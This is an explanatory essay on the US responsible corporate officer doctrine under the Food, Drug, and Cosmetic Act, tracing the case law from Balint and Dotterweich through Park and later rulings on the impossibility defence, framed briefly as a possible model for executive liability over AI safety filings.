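# The responsible corporate officer doctrine: strict criminal liability in food and drug law, and whether it could apply to AI safety submissions

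## Crimes that need no guilty mind

The responsible corporate officer doctrine is a rule of United States criminal law that lets a court convict a company officer of a violation the officer neither took part in nor knew about. Courts apply it mainly under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 (the Act), which governs food, medicines, medical devices and cosmetics, and which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) administers. When a company ships contaminated food or a drug with a misleading label, an officer who had the authority to prevent or correct the violation may be guilty of a misdemeanor, a crime less serious than a felony. Lawyers often call the rule the Park doctrine, after a 1975 Supreme Court case. It is also a possible model for deciding what should happen to an AI company's executives when a safety document the company files with a public authority turns out to be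 wrong.

*Mens Rea* (Foster, 2021), an overview for Congress, describes a crime as generally a forbidden act combined with a "mental element", which lawyers call mens rea, Latin for "guilty mind". Depending on the crime, that element may be intent, knowledge or recklessness (seeing a risk and taking it anyway). A diner who takes a stranger's umbrella, believing it is her own, is not guilty of theft because she lacks the required mental element.

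A strict liability offence requires no proof of a guilty mind. A driver doing 45 in a 30 zone is guilty of speeding even if her speedometer was broken and a mechanic had approved it the week before, because the prosecutor has to prove only her speed. The Congressional Research Service's *Mental States in Criminal Law* describes a limited category of such offences, generally involving dangerous things such as explosives and toxic substances. The theory is that anyone who handles them should expect regulation.

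Vicarious liability holds one person responsible for another's act, as when the law punishes an employer who was at home while a shop assistant sold beer to a sixteen-year-old. Strict liability alone would not make the employer guilty because, as LibreTexts' *Vicarious Liability* explains, it still requires that the accused personally did the forbidden act. A legislature can combine the two. An encyclopedia entry, also called *Vicarious Liability*, describes an employer who is guilty of an assistant's sale to a minor even though both took reasonable precautions. Criminal law mostly avoids vicarious liability for people but accepts it for companies.

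Negligence is a mild kind of fault. A surgeon who sews up a patient without counting the sponges did not mean to leave one inside, and may not have thought about it, but she is negligent because a reasonable surgeon would have counted. If she counted twice and still left one inside because the manufacturer had put eleven in a packet marked ten, she was not negligent. Under a strict liability rule, she would be guilty in both cases. An officer who built a good quality department that failed anyway is in much the same position as the surgeon with the mismarked packet, so the officer's guilt may depend on whether the Act's offence is really strict.

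### The public welfare offence

Crimes that require no guilty mind began with minor offences. In 1846 an English court applied the rule to adulterated tobacco. One of its judges, Baron Parke, reasoned that if officers had to prove knowledge, they would very seldom succeed. In 1849 a Connecticut court held that a tavernkeeper could be guilty of selling liquor to a habitual drunkard without knowing that the customer was one. Massachusetts courts ruled similarly on sellers of adulterated milk in the 1860s. The Supreme Court collected these cases in *Morissette v. United States* (1952), when it also had to explain a precedent of its own.

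That precedent was the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Balint* (1922). Prosecutors charged the defendants under the Narcotic Act of 1914 with selling derivatives of opium and coca leaves without the required official order form. The defendants objected that the indictment did not accuse them of knowing what the drugs were, and the trial court dismissed it. The Supreme Court reversed. Chief Justice Taft wrote that whether a statutory crime requires knowledge depends on what Congress intended, and that Congress may have meant to omit the requirement where proving knowledge would obstruct the law's purpose. A dealer in dangerous drugs had to find out "at his peril" what he was selling.

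Taft thought Congress had weighed the injustice of punishing an innocent seller against the danger to innocent buyers, and chosen to protect the buyers. The seller could find out the facts, and the government would struggle to prove what the seller knew. He also rejected the argument that punishing someone ignorant of the facts violates due process.

*Balint* is a slightly odd foundation, partly because nobody appeared for the defendants, so the justices heard only the government's side. The crime was also a felony carrying up to five years in prison rather than a petty offence, as the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, pointed out in *USA v. Marschall* (2023). The Supreme Court has since described the holding more narrowly, as requiring prosecutors to show that the sellers knew they were selling drugs, but not that they knew these were drugs the statute covered.

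On its broadest reading, *Balint* would have removed the requirement of a guilty mind from every federal crime whose text did not mention one. The government nearly won that point against Morissette, who sold fruit in summer and collected scrap iron in winter. In December 1948 he went deer hunting on an Air Force practice range in Michigan. He didn't get a deer, so he loaded three tons of rusting bomb casings onto his truck to pay for the trip, and sold them for $84. He took them in broad daylight and told investigators everything, including that he had thought the casings were abandoned. The trial judge refused to let the jury consider that belief, and sentenced him to two months in prison or a $200 fine for converting government property.

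The Supreme Court threw out the conviction. Justice Robert Jackson's opinion put *Balint* in a separate category, the "public welfare offenses". He traced these offenses to industrial machinery, fast traffic, crowded cities and the wide distribution of food and drugs, which had made carelessness dangerous to large numbers of strangers. Legislatures responded with detailed duties, and with crimes that often consisted of neglect or inaction, whether or not anyone was harmed. The accused could usually have prevented the violation with no more care than society might reasonably expect of someone in that position. The penalties were commonly small, with no grave damage to the offender's reputation.

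Stealing did not fit this description. It is among the oldest crimes, it carries heavy penalties and disgrace, and courts had always required intent. The absence of intent from the statute's wording therefore could not be read as a decision to drop that requirement.

Jackson had some doubts about public welfare offences themselves. He noticed that Taft's argument from obstruction was circular, because requiring intent obstructs a statute's purpose only if one assumes that the purpose was to convict without it. He declined to draw a precise line between crimes that need a mental element and crimes that do not, and said he knew of no court that had drawn one. He also noted an older doubt about prison. In 1918 Benjamin Cardozo, then a New York judge, upheld fines on employers for unintended breaches of a labour law but expressly left open whether the state could jail them. Cardozo's reservation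 still matters because a food and drug misdemeanor carries up to a year in prison.

Since then the courts have become more inclined to require a guilty mind. As the Ninth Circuit describes the current law, judges presume that Congress wanted a culpable mental state for each element that turns innocent conduct into a crime, even when the text is silent, unless there is a convincing reason not to. The Supreme Court applied that presumption in *Staples v. United States* (1994), where it required proof that the owner of an unregistered machinegun knew the features that made it one, partly because the offence carried a possible ten-year sentence. But the Court has kept an exception for regulatory offences with minor penalties, and the Act's misdemeanor is a standard example. In *Marschall* neither side disputed that the misdemeanor was a strict liability offence.

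### What the Act forbids and how it punishes

Section 331 of the Act lists the prohibited acts, and section 333 sets the penalties for committing them. The list in the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* opens with the words "The following acts and the causing thereof are prohibited". The word "causing" extends the offence beyond the person who loads the truck, since someone can cause a shipment without touching the goods.

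The first item on the list is putting into interstate commerce any food, drug, device, tobacco product or cosmetic that is adulterated or misbranded. Adulteration covers products that are contaminated or improperly made. It can also cover the conditions in which a product is held. According to Keller and Heckman's *FDA's Strict Criminal Liability Standard has Far-Reaching Consequences*, the charge in the Park case was that a supermarket chain held food in an insanitary warehouse.

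A drug is misbranded if its labelling is inadequate, or is false or misleading "in any particular", and labelling includes any printed matter that accompanies the product. In the Ninth Circuit case, Richard Marschall, a naturopath who had lost his licence, sold a garlic extract and a larch-tree starch in March 2020 as a remedy for viral infections, and an undercover FDA agent bought the $140 kit. Prosecutors charged that the enclosed sheets falsely presented him as a naturopathic doctor, with "N.D." after his name, and that the products were missing from a list of registered drugs. They did not need to prove that the kit was ineffective. Marschall was sentenced to eight months in prison, although investigators found no evidence that anyone had come to harm.

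Section 331 also covers inspections and paperwork. It is an offence to refuse entry to an inspector, or to fail to keep certain records or file certain reports. The paragraphs differ on whether the offender must act knowingly. One forbids a "knowingly false statement" in documents about certain imports, and another punishes only a "knowing and willful" failure to give a required notice about food. But the paragraph on required reports about medical devices and tobacco products forbids any report that is false or misleading in a material respect, and does not mention knowledge. Read literally, it covers an honest mistake if the mistake is material.

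Most of the prohibitions in section 331 have no mental element, for a practical reason. They also support civil remedies, in which a court orders a company to stop or the government seizes the goods. The Ninth Circuit observed that these remedies could not get bad drugs off the market promptly if they worked only against distributors who knew the drugs were bad. This explains the section's wording rather well, but it is a weaker argument for sending people to prison under the same words. Courts rely on *Balint* and its successors to justify that.

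Section 333 has two main tiers. An ordinary violation is a misdemeanor, but it becomes a felony if the offender has a previous conviction under the section or acted with intent to defraud or mislead. Intent to mislead the FDA, rather than a customer, is enough, according to Subject to Inquiry, a blog of the law firm McGuireWoods.

| Offence | Mental element | Longest prison term | Highest fine in the Act | Usual ceiling for an individual under general federal law |
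|---|---|---|---|---|
| First violation | None | 1 year | $1,000 | $100,000, or $250,000 if someone dies |
| Violation after an earlier conviction | None, according to the Ninth Circuit | 3 years | $10,000 | $250,000 |
| Violation with intent to defraud or mislead | Intent | 3 years | $10,000 | $250,000 |

The fines printed in the Act are misleadingly low, because a general statute on federal fines lets a court fine up to the greatest of several amounts, and section 333(a) does not exempt its offences from that statute. The Justice Department (2024) lists the amounts in a manual for prosecutors. A separate provision allows a still larger fine, based on the gain or loss from the offence. A company can be fined up to $200,000 for a misdemeanor of this class, twice the maximum for an individual, or up to $500,000 if someone dies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sentencing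 Classification and Default Federal Criminal Fines by Authorized Prison Term*.

The surprising entry in the table is the felony for repeat offenders, which Marschall challenged on appeal. He argued that a crime carrying three years in prison must require knowledge that the goods were misbranded. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, because Congress had based the felony on a misdemeanor that requires no knowledge and had required intent only for the other route to a felony. The judges added that an earlier conviction largely substitutes for a guilty mind, because it warns the offender personally that the field is dangerous and closely regulated. By that logic, an officer with one misdemeanor conviction risks a felony conviction for the next violation without proof of knowledge.

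Under the U.S. Code, a dealer who receives goods and passes them on in good faith is exempt from the misdemeanor penalties if the dealer tells the FDA, on request, who supplied them. A seller who holds a signed guaranty from the supplier that the goods comply is also exempt for certain violations. There is no general exception for a manufacturer that took every care. Anyone who knowingly and intentionally adulterates a drug in a way likely to cause serious harm or death faces a heavier penalty of up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

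### The company and the officer

A company can act only through people, so federal courts hold it responsible for what employees do in their jobs. *Caring About Corporate Due Care* (2020), a law review article critical of that rule, cites a case that applied it to employees who had acted against instructions. The same reasoning does not make an officer responsible, because a clerk who mislabels a bottle works for the company, not its president. Section 333 punishes "any person", and the Act defines a person to include both individuals and corporations. But as a Harvard student paper, *Criminal Liability Under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1995), points out, the text left unclear whether a company and the individuals acting for it could be guilty of the same violation. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943) that they could. An officer can also be convicted when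 the company is not. In *Dotterweich*, the president's conviction stood although the jury could not agree about the company, as the FDA's copy of the decision records. Something about the officer's own position must connect them to the violation, but the Act does not define what.

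## What makes an officer responsible: Dotterweich and Park

In two cases 32 years apart, the Supreme Court set out what connects an officer to a violation. Dotterweich involved a small drug company in Buffalo, and Park involved a supermarket chain with mice in its warehouse. The Court calls the connection a "responsible relation", and an officer has it if the officer's position carried the power to prevent or correct the violation. That definition comes mostly from Park. The justices introduced the phrase in Dotterweich but refused to explain it.

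### A drug repacker in Buffalo

Joseph Dotterweich was president and general manager of the Buffalo Pharmacal Company, which bought drugs from manufacturers, repacked them under its own label and filled orders by mail. He was convicted over two products, which *Criminal Liability of Corporate Officers for Strict Liability Offenses* (Brickey, 1982) describes from the court papers. One was a laxative sold as "Hinkle" pills, after a standard formula that had once included strychnine. The National Formulary, an official book of drug standards, had since dropped the strychnine, but Buffalo Pharmacal's tablets still contained it. Although the label listed it, the tablets were misbranded because the name implied the current formula. The other product was digitalis, a heart drug, at less than half the strength on the label. Buffalo Pharmacal had bought the tablets from another supplier. The two sides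 disputed when the tablets had lost their strength, and the jury found only that it happened before Buffalo Pharmacal shipped them. The company would probably have needed a chemical test to notice.

Prosecutors charged both the company and Dotterweich, dropped some of the counts and took three to the jury. They did not suggest that he knew about either problem or had shipped anything himself. Lerner (2017) points out in *The Trial of Joseph Dotterweich* that they also did not try to prove that he or the company had been careless. The defence lawyer repeatedly tried to raise what everyone at the trial came to call "the question of good faith", with almost no success. The judge conceded that the government's theory seemed bizarre and unfair, but he applied it.

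The jury convicted Dotterweich on all three counts and could not agree about the company. The judge fined him $500 on each count, suspended two of the fines and put him on probation, according to the FDA's *U. S. v. Buffalo Pharmacal Co., Inc., and Joseph H. Dotterweich*.

A federal appeals court threw out the conviction because of the Act's exemption for dealers who hold a supplier's guaranty. Normally only the dealer would get a guaranty, and the judges found it hard to believe that Congress would let an employee's guilt depend on whether the employer had asked for one. They concluded that only the dealer could commit the offence, and that the dealer was the company unless the company was merely a front for its president.

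The Supreme Court reinstated the conviction by five votes to four in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). Justice Felix Frankfurter, writing for the majority, answered that a guaranty protects everyone involved in a shipment, so the lack of one exposes everyone involved. He also thought the Act would be largely ineffective if only the company could be guilty, as the appeals court had held, because few food and drug businesses were run by a single owner without a company. An officer who shipped mislabelled drugs on purpose would go free, and the company would pay a fine that some manufacturers already regarded as a "license fee". Courts had convicted officers under the 1906 law that the 1938 Act was meant to toughen, and Frankfurter did not believe Congress had exempted them by accident.

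Frankfurter then held that the guilty people in a company were all those with a "responsible share in the furtherance of the transaction which the statute outlaws". He admitted that this could be hard on someone who knew nothing. But, much as Taft had reasoned in *Balint*, he thought Congress had preferred to burden people who could at least inform themselves before joining the trade, rather than a public that could not protect itself. He would not list the employees who had a responsible share, or even give examples, because he thought that "too treacherous", and he wrote that attempting a formula would be "mischievous futility". He left the matter to the good sense of prosecutors, the guidance of trial judges and the judgment of juries.

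On its face, the phrase covers many people. The clerk who put the Hinkle label on the bottle furthered the transaction as directly as anyone. According to Brickey, the government addressed this in its brief by telling the Court that the FDA avoided prosecuting underlings who followed instructions, and that nobody had charged the employees who bottled, labelled and shipped Dotterweich's drugs. About 30% of the 204 prosecutions of companies in 1942 had also named individuals, all of whom made policy or had some discretion in their work. But the government did not want the Court to make this practice a legal rule. It argued that clerks should remain open to prosecution if they meant to defraud, or if they caused a violation by carelessly disobeying instructions.

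The legal basis for the conviction was also uncertain. Frankfurter said that, strictly speaking, the company commits the offence and those who "aid and abet" it are equally guilty. Ordinarily, someone who aids and abets a crime must know what is going on and intend to help. Dotterweich did not know, so ordinary accomplice law cannot explain his conviction. The Court needed another theory but did not spell one out until 1975.

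Justice Frank Murphy, dissenting for four justices, began from the principle that guilt is personal. He wrote that the company and its shareholders might have a claim against Dotterweich for mismanagement, but that Congress had to clearly authorize a criminal conviction for something a man neither did nor knew about. Murphy found no such authorization in the Act, which mentions persons, individuals and corporations but never officers. Congress had named officers in other statutes when it wanted to hold them liable.

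Congress had also twice considered making officers expressly liable in food and drug law. In 1906 the Senate passed a clause that would have made the responsible officer punishable for the company's violation, but the final law omitted it. Several drafts of the 1938 Act contained a clause covering directors, officers and agents who "authorized, ordered, or did" any part of a violation, but Congress deleted it. Frankfurter thought the drafters only wanted to shorten the bill, and cited a statement in a Senate report that it had become shorter without losing any effective provision.

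Murphy seems to have the better argument on this history, because the deleted clause was narrower than the rule the Court adopted, a point he made only in a footnote. A Senate report on an early draft explained that the clause was not meant for directors who gave lawful instructions that subordinates carried out unlawfully on their own initiative. Dotterweich might well have escaped liability under it. So even if Congress dropped the clause as unnecessary, it is hard to see how doing so approved a harsher rule. But Frankfurter's argument about the deliberate fraudster is also strong, and Murphy did not answer it. The two justices could have compromised on liability for officers who had ordered or known of a violation, but nobody on the Court proposed that.

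### A supermarket chain in Philadelphia

For the next three decades most prosecutions resembled Dotterweich's. The typical defendant ran a small business and supervised the work that had gone wrong, so the cases rarely showed how far up a large company responsibility might go.

One case shows how long an officer's responsibility lasts. Shapiro was president and co-owner of a cookie company, and was on probation for an earlier violation when he agreed to sell the plant. The contract gave the buyer "operations and management" from April 10. Inspectors found insanitary conditions on April 23 and 24, three days before the sale was due to close. Shapiro argued that the plant was no longer really his. Brickey recounts that a federal appeals court disagreed in 1974, because he was still the president and owned all the assets. He could have closed the plant until the buyer took over, demanded written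 assurances from the buyer, or cleaned the plant himself.

By then the FDA was focusing on more senior executives. In 1972 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported worsening sanitation in the food industry. The FDA warned the trade associations, was dissatisfied with their response, and wrote to the presidents of several food chains. It told each president that it regarded him as the person with ultimate authority to order corrections and would hold him accountable if they were not made.

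John Park was president and chief executive of Acme Markets, a national chain with about 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. In April 1970 the FDA wrote to him about Acme's warehouse in Philadelphia, where he had his office. Inspectors had found rodent nests and gnawed holes among the bales of flour there. In November and December 1971 inspectors spent 12 days at the Baltimore warehouse and found much the same, including mouse pellets in the room where meat hung and a hole chewed in a bale of lime Jello. The FDA wrote to Park again in January 1972. When inspectors returned in March, the warehouse was cleaner, but they still found signs of rodents and some contaminated food.

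Prosecutors charged Acme and Park with five counts of causing food to become adulterated in the Baltimore warehouse. Four counts concerned the first inspection and one the second. Acme pleaded guilty, but Park went to trial and was the only witness in his own defence.

Park testified that Acme assigned each part of its operations to particular people with their own staff, and that he left sanitation to "dependable subordinates". After the January letter, he had consulted the company's head of legal affairs, who told him that the vice-president in charge of Baltimore was already investigating and would take corrective action. He said he did not believe he could have done anything more constructive. On cross-examination, he conceded that, apart from the Baltimore vice-president, the same people were responsible for sanitation in both cities. He also agreed that the system "wasn't working perfectly"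 and that he was responsible for any result that occurred in the company.

Park's lawyer asked the jurors to imagine running hundreds of shops, and argued that anyone in that position could only hire people they trusted and delegate the work. The prosecutor replied that Park had a system, that only Park could change it, and that it had failed three times. The jury convicted him on every count, and the judge fined him $50 for each.

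Park appealed his conviction, which carried a $250 fine, and won. The appeals court accepted that the prosecution did not have to prove he knew of any wrongdoing, but held that it had to prove some "wrongful action" by him, such as gross negligence in his duties. The government took the case to the Supreme Court, which restored the conviction six to three in *United States v. Park* (1975).

### What prosecutors must prove

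Chief Justice Warren Burger's opinion for the majority contains the closest thing to a definition of the offence. Against an officer who took no part in the violation, the prosecution must prove:

1. Someone committed a violation of the Act, such as holding food where rodents could contaminate it.
2. The officer's position in the company carried the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation, or to correct it promptly.
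3. The officer failed to do so.

The prosecution does not have to prove that the officer knew about the violation, took part in it or was careless. It must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, including that the officer had the power to do something about the violation. The officer may argue in defense that preventing it was impossible.

Most of the argument at a trial is therefore likely to be about authority. In Park's case, the two sides effectively agreed that the food had crossed state lines and was in the warehouse for sale, and the judge told the jury to concentrate on Park's position. An officer's failure to act is also rarely in doubt once the prosecution has proved that she had the power to prevent a violation and that it happened anyway. Burger held that this failure is enough to connect the officer to the violation, which explains how someone can "cause" adulteration from an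 office in another city.

A job title alone is not enough to make an officer responsible. The trial judge told the jurors that Park's being president did not require them to find him guilty, and Burger relied on that warning when he upheld the conviction. The prosecution proved authority with a company bylaw that gave the chief executive "general and active supervision" of Acme's business, and with testimony from Acme's head of legal affairs that Park delegated routine work but remained responsible for making the company's parts work together. Burger added that juries may want more than bylaws. A prosecutor will probably look for evidence of who could approve spending, stop a shipment or dismiss the person in charge.

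Burger wrote that authority brings a duty to seek out and remedy violations and a primary duty to put measures in place that prevent them. An officer who waits for reports and then responds well has performed only the duty to remedy.

The dates in Park's case show how much the duty to prevent violations can matter. Four of his five convictions were for conditions that inspectors found in Baltimore in November and December 1971. The FDA did not write to him about Baltimore until January 1972, so nothing he did in response could have undone those violations. His only earlier warning was about Philadelphia, and the prosecution used it to show that he should have stopped trusting his system.

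The duty to seek out violations is supposed to stop officers from protecting themselves with ignorance, since an officer might be safer not asking if liability required knowledge. In a later prosecution of two egg company executives, the government told an appeals court that the doctrine gives executives a "robust incentive" to look for unlawful activity rather than insulate themselves from it, the law firm Venable (2017) reports.

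### Three officers

Suppose a company makes eye drops at a plant in Ohio, and another of its divisions makes contact lenses in Texas. A technician in Ohio skips a sterility test, and a contaminated batch reaches pharmacies in six states. The drops are adulterated, so there is a violation.

The chief executive has never visited the plant or heard of the technician. She hired an experienced head of quality and left testing to him. But she can set the testing budget, require a second signature before any batch leaves, and replace the head of quality. Petrin (2012), in *Circumscribing the "Prosecutor's Ticket to Tag the Elite"*, a critique of the doctrine, describes it as reaching people who control business policies as well as those who control activities, and she controls the policies. A prosecutor could bring a case against her. She might tell the jury that nobody can watch every test in a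 large company, but Burger anticipated a similar argument from Park. He wrote that even if a president could not control daily conditions in 874 shops, he might still be able to keep 16 warehouses clean.

The plant manager is easier to prosecute. He can stop the production line and hold back a batch, and he decides how closely anyone supervises the technician. His guilt would not clear the chief executive, because the Court said that responsibility need not rest with a single person. If the manager had asked for a second tester and head office had refused, he would probably still be responsible, since he could have held the batch until somebody tested it. If head office had taken away his power to hold batches, the prosecution would find it much harder to prove his authority.

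The vice-president who runs the lens division in Texas outranks the plant manager but cannot give orders at the Ohio plant, so he has no responsible relation to the violation, even if he heard that the plant was skipping tests. He would not usually be liable as an accomplice either, because knowing about a crime or silently approving of it is generally not enough without some help or encouragement.

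The chief executive could therefore be convicted despite knowing nothing, while the vice-president, who knew, could not. This strange result follows from treating the offence as a failure to use power. The vice-president's position would change if he also sat on a company-wide safety committee that could stop any shipment. He would then have authority over the Ohio plant, at least on paper, and a jury would have to decide whether he had it in practice.

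### Strict liability or negligence?

Suppose the chief executive shows that her system was as good as any reasonable company's. She should be acquitted if the offence is a form of negligence, but if it is strict, her care does not matter as long as she had the power to prevent the violation.

The majority opinion in *Park* contains passages that support both sides. Burger wrote that a responsible relation "imports some measure of blameworthiness". He also quoted Justice Jackson's remark in *Morissette* that reasonable care would usually prevent such an offence. Norman Abrams, a law professor, argued in 1981 that such passages left courts free to convict only officers who had fallen below a standard of care.

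Justice Potter Stewart, who dissented with Justices Marshall and Powell, thought the majority in *United States v. Park* had already required negligence. He described its account of the officer's duty as "the language of negligence" and agreed with it, but he objected that the trial judge had not explained this to the jury. The judge had told jurors to convict if Park had a responsible relation to the situation, without saying what made someone responsible. Stewart called this a tautology, because it told them to find Park guilty if they concluded that he was guilty. He would have required a clear instruction that Park's conduct had to amount at least to ordinary negligence.

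When Park's lawyer asked the trial judge to define the responsible relationship, the judge replied that under *Dotterweich* it was a question for the jury and apparently not something a court could define. He added that he disagreed with that decision and would therefore stick to it. The majority accepted that a more precise instruction would have been better, but decided that the jury must have understood the issue from the trial as a whole.

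Stewart was right that the jury was not told it had to find negligence, but that makes it hard to accept his view that the majority required it. If the majority had thought negligence was part of the offence, it could hardly have upheld the conviction. It also rejected the appeals court's demand for "wrongful action" and held officers to the "highest standard of foresight and vigilance", which is stricter than the reasonable care required by negligence law.

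Brickey offers a better explanation of "blameworthiness". She argues that Burger meant a factual link rather than moral fault. An officer is to blame for a violation in the sense that the officer had the power to stop it and did not, much as a dead battery is to blame for a car that will not start. This reading fits the passage, since Burger immediately went on to explain that authority to prevent a violation and failure to do so are enough for a case, though it slightly strains the word.

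Burger also cited a 1948 amendment, passed by the Senate, that would have limited criminal liability to violations committed "willfully or as a result of gross negligence". Negotiators from the two houses dropped the change from the final bill. This is decent evidence that Congress knew the offence was severe and left it alone. It does not show why the negotiators dropped the change, or settle the dispute over ordinary negligence, which is a lower bar than gross negligence and was not in the amendment.

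Brickey's analysis also makes clear that the officer is punished for failing to do what the position required, which is the basis for liability in *Park*, and not for someone else's crime. Murphy had called the liability in *Dotterweich* vicarious. On his view, a court would first look for an offence by the employees who packed and shipped the drugs, and then attribute it to their president. Basing liability on the officer's own failure supplies the theory that Frankfurter's remark about aiding and abetting did not. It also explains why the vice-president in Texas is not liable, however senior he is.

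So the offence is best described as strict liability for the officer's own omission, limited by the officer's power to act. In practice it may look a lot like negligence. Brickey found no evidence that Buffalo Pharmacal had any system for checking that its labels were accurate, and Park had kept relying on people who had already let one warehouse become infested with mice. A jury that had to find negligence might well have convicted both men. Negligence would be harder to prove for the digitalis, because nobody at the company could have told by looking that the tablets were weak, but Dotterweich could have had them tested or obtained a guaranty.

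Lerner replies that the government never had to prove any of this. He writes that prosecutors kept fault out of Dotterweich's trial but hinted at it in their briefs on appeal. He concludes that the doctrine is unnecessary where the evidence shows personal fault and unjust where it does not. The injustice is real, but "unnecessary" is too strong, since a prosecutor may have good reason to think that an officer was careless and still be unable to prove it. From the beginning, public welfare offences were meant largely to spare the government from having to prove carelessness, so no one can tell from a conviction whether the officer was careless or merely in charge.

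Stewart warned that although Park's fine was small, the same kind of conviction could support a year in prison, or up to three years for a repeat conviction, which would be a felony. Courts have since imprisoned officers under the doctrine, including the two egg executives, who received three months each, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Prison Sentence for Responsible Corporate Actors Upheld*. The Supreme Court declined to hear the executives' case in May 2017, which left *Park* as the law, the law firm Liskow (2017) reported.

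## When prevention was impossible: delegation and the one defence

An officer who had authority over a violation has one defence left on the facts, that it could not have been prevented or corrected. In *Park*, the U.S. Supreme Court demanded the highest foresight and vigilance from officers but said the Act does not require what is "objectively impossible". An officer may therefore claim to have been "powerless".

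The impossibility defence is much narrower than a due-diligence defence, which acquits an accused who proves they took all reasonable care. Under *Park*, an officer who took reasonable care can still be guilty if greater care would have prevented the violation.

The word "powerless" comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Wiesenfeld Warehouse Co.* (1964). Prosecutors had charged a public storage warehouse in Florida with holding food in a building open to rodents, birds and insects. The trial judge dismissed the charges because he thought the relevant prohibition covered tampering with labels, not merely storing goods. The Supreme Court reversed. The warehouse had also argued that a business like it was powerless to prevent this kind of contamination, however much care it took. Justice Stewart, who later dissented in *Park*, answered that whether this was true had to be decided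 on evidence at trial.

The defence began as a defendant's argument that the Court declined to consider. Burger adopted it eleven years later, but it did not help Park. His lawyer had asked the trial judge for only two jury instructions, one on reading criminal statutes strictly and one on Park's job title. Neither addressed whether Park lacked the power to prevent the violation, so the Court did not decide whether his evidence would have justified an instruction on it.

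### Who must prove what

The officer has to raise the claim that prevention was impossible and bring enough evidence to make it a real issue. The prosecution must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that the officer had the power to prevent or correct the violation. This division of the burden comes from a passage in *Park* that the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts quoted and analysed in detail in *United States v. New England Grocers Supply Co.* (1980).

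An officer who claims that prevention was impossible must first produce some evidence, though slight testimony can be enough. The Ninth Circuit took this standard from entrapment, the claim that the police induced a crime, in *United States v. Y. Hata & Company, Limited* (1976). The trial judge decides whether the evidence raises a genuine question of fact. If it does, and the officer asks for an instruction, the judge should tell the jury about the defence. Most of the officers who have tried the defence failed at this first stage, so courts have had little occasion to decide what the prosecution must do to disprove it.

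In footnote 19 of *Park*, Burger gives his only hint about what counts as impossible, a remark about Acme's 874 shops and 16 warehouses. It suggests that impossibility should be judged by the particular violation rather than the size of the officer's whole job. Even a chief executive responsible for that many sites can ask 16 warehouse managers for a weekly report on mice.

However, the footnote compares full control of the shops with elementary hygiene in the warehouses, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the number of sites and how much from the simplicity of the task. It also does not excuse an officer for mice in one of the 874 shops, because Burger assumed only for the sake of argument that full control was impossible there.

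### Birds and mice

In *Hata*, FDA inspectors found birds flying in and out of a food warehouse on Maui, perching on the sprinkler pipes and eating from bags of rice. The company and its president, Minoru Hata, had known about the birds since at least August 1971 and had tried various devices to keep them out. By the time of the inspections in May and June 1972, they were planning to enclose the food in a huge wire cage. They said they were powerless to build it because the materials had not arrived from the mainland. The trial judge refused to instruct the jury on impossibility, and the jury convicted both Hata and the company on the count about rice.

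The Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions. Hata had not seriously considered a wire cage until the spring of 1972, though it was not a novel idea. The judges thought that someone with far less than the highest foresight would have seen the need for one in August 1971. Hata's side claimed in a brief that materials were hard to get, but there was no evidence of this. The court considered what Hata could have done from the day he knew about the birds, rather than on the day the inspectors came. His company's lawyer had called the cage "a perfect setup against these birds", which probably weakened his defence, because it is harder to explain why nobody had tried a simple and effective remedy sooner.

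The government had argued for a still narrower defence, open only to officers, not companies, and only if the officer could not have prevented the violation even by suspending the food business. The court did not rule on this. If the government was right, very little is left of the defence, because a business can avoid almost any violation by not selling food.

The same three Ninth Circuit judges decided *United States v. Starr* (1976) on the same day. Dean Starr was secretary-treasurer of a food company and ran its warehouse, which mice had invaded after somebody ploughed the field next door. An inspector found numerous violations in the autumn of 1972. Another company officer reprimanded the janitor, Marks, in front of the inspector and ordered him to correct the violations. When the inspector returned a month later, Marks said the mice were still there and he had not followed the order.

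Starr was convicted on three counts and fined $200 on each. He argued on appeal that the mice were a natural phenomenon and that Marks had sabotaged the company. The judges replied that anyone with minimal foresight would expect rodents to flee a freshly ploughed field. They found no evidence of sabotage before the first inspection. By the second inspection, Starr had had nearly a month to act, and he admitted he never checked on Marks's progress.

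### Why delegation is not enough

Starr told the court that he had expected the janitor to take care of the problem: "That is what I hired him for." The Ninth Circuit answered that an officer's duty includes anticipating and counteracting the shortcomings of the people he delegates to, whether they fail "through neglect or design".

This follows from *Park*, because delegating a task does not remove the officer's own power to prevent a violation. Starr could still have inspected the warehouse, sent another employee or cleaned it himself. If hiring competent people were enough, the officers of a large company would also be safer from conviction than those of a small one, because there would be more layers of staff between them and the violation. Competent staff may still help an officer show great care or get a lighter sentence. Starr's trial judge at first treated Marks's conduct as a matter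 of mitigation.

An officer cannot escape liability by handing work in his own department to a subordinate, but he may escape it for a colleague's department, because the division of work between officers can show that he never had authority there. In *United States v. Gel Spice Co., Inc.* (1984), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York tried two brothers over rodents in a Brooklyn spice warehouse. The judge convicted Barry Engel, the president, who left daily management of the plant to an employee but chose the sanitation methods and hired and fired the exterminators. Andre Engel, the vice-president, had been at the warehouse during three of the inspections, but he ran sales and was filling in for his brother. The judge acquitted him because the prosecution had not proved that he had authority over sanitation.

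### Extraordinary care

Lower courts have disagreed about what an officer with clear authority must show. The fullest discussion is in *New England Grocers*, where a magistrate had convicted a food company's president and two vice-presidents over rodents in its warehouse but acquitted the warehouse's sanitation officer.

On appeal, Judge Caffrey of the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts considered two readings of *Park*. On the first, an officer who claims impossibility is only denying that he had the authority to fix the problem. This adds almost nothing, because the prosecution must prove authority anyway. On the second, an officer who had full authority is still not guilty if he exercised "extraordinary care" and could not prevent the violation. Caffrey found support for both readings but chose the second. He was inclined towards the more lenient reading because a repeat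 conviction carried severe penalties.

Caffrey reversed all three convictions. The magistrate had convicted the president merely for being president, and had found that keeping the warehouse clean was not "objectively impossible" without saying whether he was sure of this beyond a reasonable doubt. Caffrey sent the case back for new findings instead of acquitting the officers.

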